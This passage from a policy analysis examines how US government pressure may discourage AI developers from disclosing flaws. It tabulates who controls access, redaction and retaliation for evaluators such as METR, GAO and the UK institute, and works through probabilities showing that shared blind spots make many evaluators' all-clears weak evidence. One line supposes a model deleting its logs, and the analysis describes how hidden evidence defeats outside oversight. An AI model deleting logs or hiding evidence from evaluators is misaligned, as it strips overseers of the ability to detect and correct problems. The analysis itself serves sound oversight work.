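The June episode gave every developer a reason to worry about disclosing flaws, because Anthropic had lost worldwide access to its two newest models over a report of one weakness. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had also begun to choose which organisations could use new models, although a White House official denied that it approves releases. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the government's testing framework "voluntary" in name only. A company that depends on officials' goodwill for each launch may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses them.

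Anthropic has shown little sign of such hesitation since June. It disclosed the four hacking incidents between late July and early September, and gave METR access in October. It also promised in June to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to show them its reports on misuse before publication. Seeing the reports early gives officials a chance to object, but the promise does not let them block publication.

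Developers therefore have a plausible motive to stay silent, but there is no known case in which the designation or the export controls caused them to do so. A developer could have dropped a report without outsiders ever hearing about it. The clearest effect of American pressure on outside evidence is that it interrupted British testing, which reduced what the British government could find out.

### When several sources count as one

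Most of the published detail about the tests of Fable 5's safeguards by Amazon, Anthropic and the US centre came from a single post by Anthropic, so anyone assessing those safeguards in June might have overestimated how many independent sources they had. Judging how independent sources are requires tracing who gave each one access, who could change its report and who could punish it.

| Source | Who gives access | Who can redact | Who can retaliate |
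|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Nobody, for products on public sale | GAO | Congress, through the budget |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, by ending access |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, by ending the agreements |
| Developers' incident reports | The developer | The developer | The US government, through contracts and export controls |
| Reports under California's law | The developer, as the law requires | The developer, within limits; the state keeps incident reports confidential | The federal government, by attacking the law |
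| International AI Safety Report | Mostly nobody, since it uses published research | Its writers | Governments, by withdrawing support |
| UK institute | Developers, under American influence | The institute and British ministers | Developers and the US government, by cutting access |

Sources' dependence on the same permission matters most when they are all reassuring. Suppose again that 20 of every 100 models have a serious problem, and that each evaluator misses 40% of these problems but never raises a false alarm. One all-clear lowers the chance that a model has a serious problem from 20% to 9%. If three evaluators work independently and all give the all-clear, the chance falls to 1.6%.

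Now suppose that, in 6 of the 20 problem models, the evidence lies in material the developer shows to no one. Each evaluator still misses 8 problem models, these 6 plus 2 of the other 14. One all-clear lowers the chance that a model has a problem by as much as before, but three lower it only to 7%. A hundred more evaluators would barely change this, because they would all miss the same 6 models. A developer could keep adding evaluators and truthfully advertise their number without giving the public much more reason for confidence.

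Bad news needs less corroboration than reassuring news. If one evaluator has clear records of a model deleting its logs, reassuring reports from three others don't refute them. A report that a developer allowed is also more believable if it is unflattering, because the developer had a reason to object to it.

Sources that share one weakness may not share others. METR and the UK institute both need Anthropic's permission to examine its unreleased models, so both could miss something the company hides from all outsiders. But Anthropic can redact METR's report, while the institute decides with British ministers what to publish. If both have seen the same problem, Anthropic's redactions alone can't keep it from the public. GAO depends on neither Anthropic nor ministers, but it would have to wait until the model went on sale to examine it.
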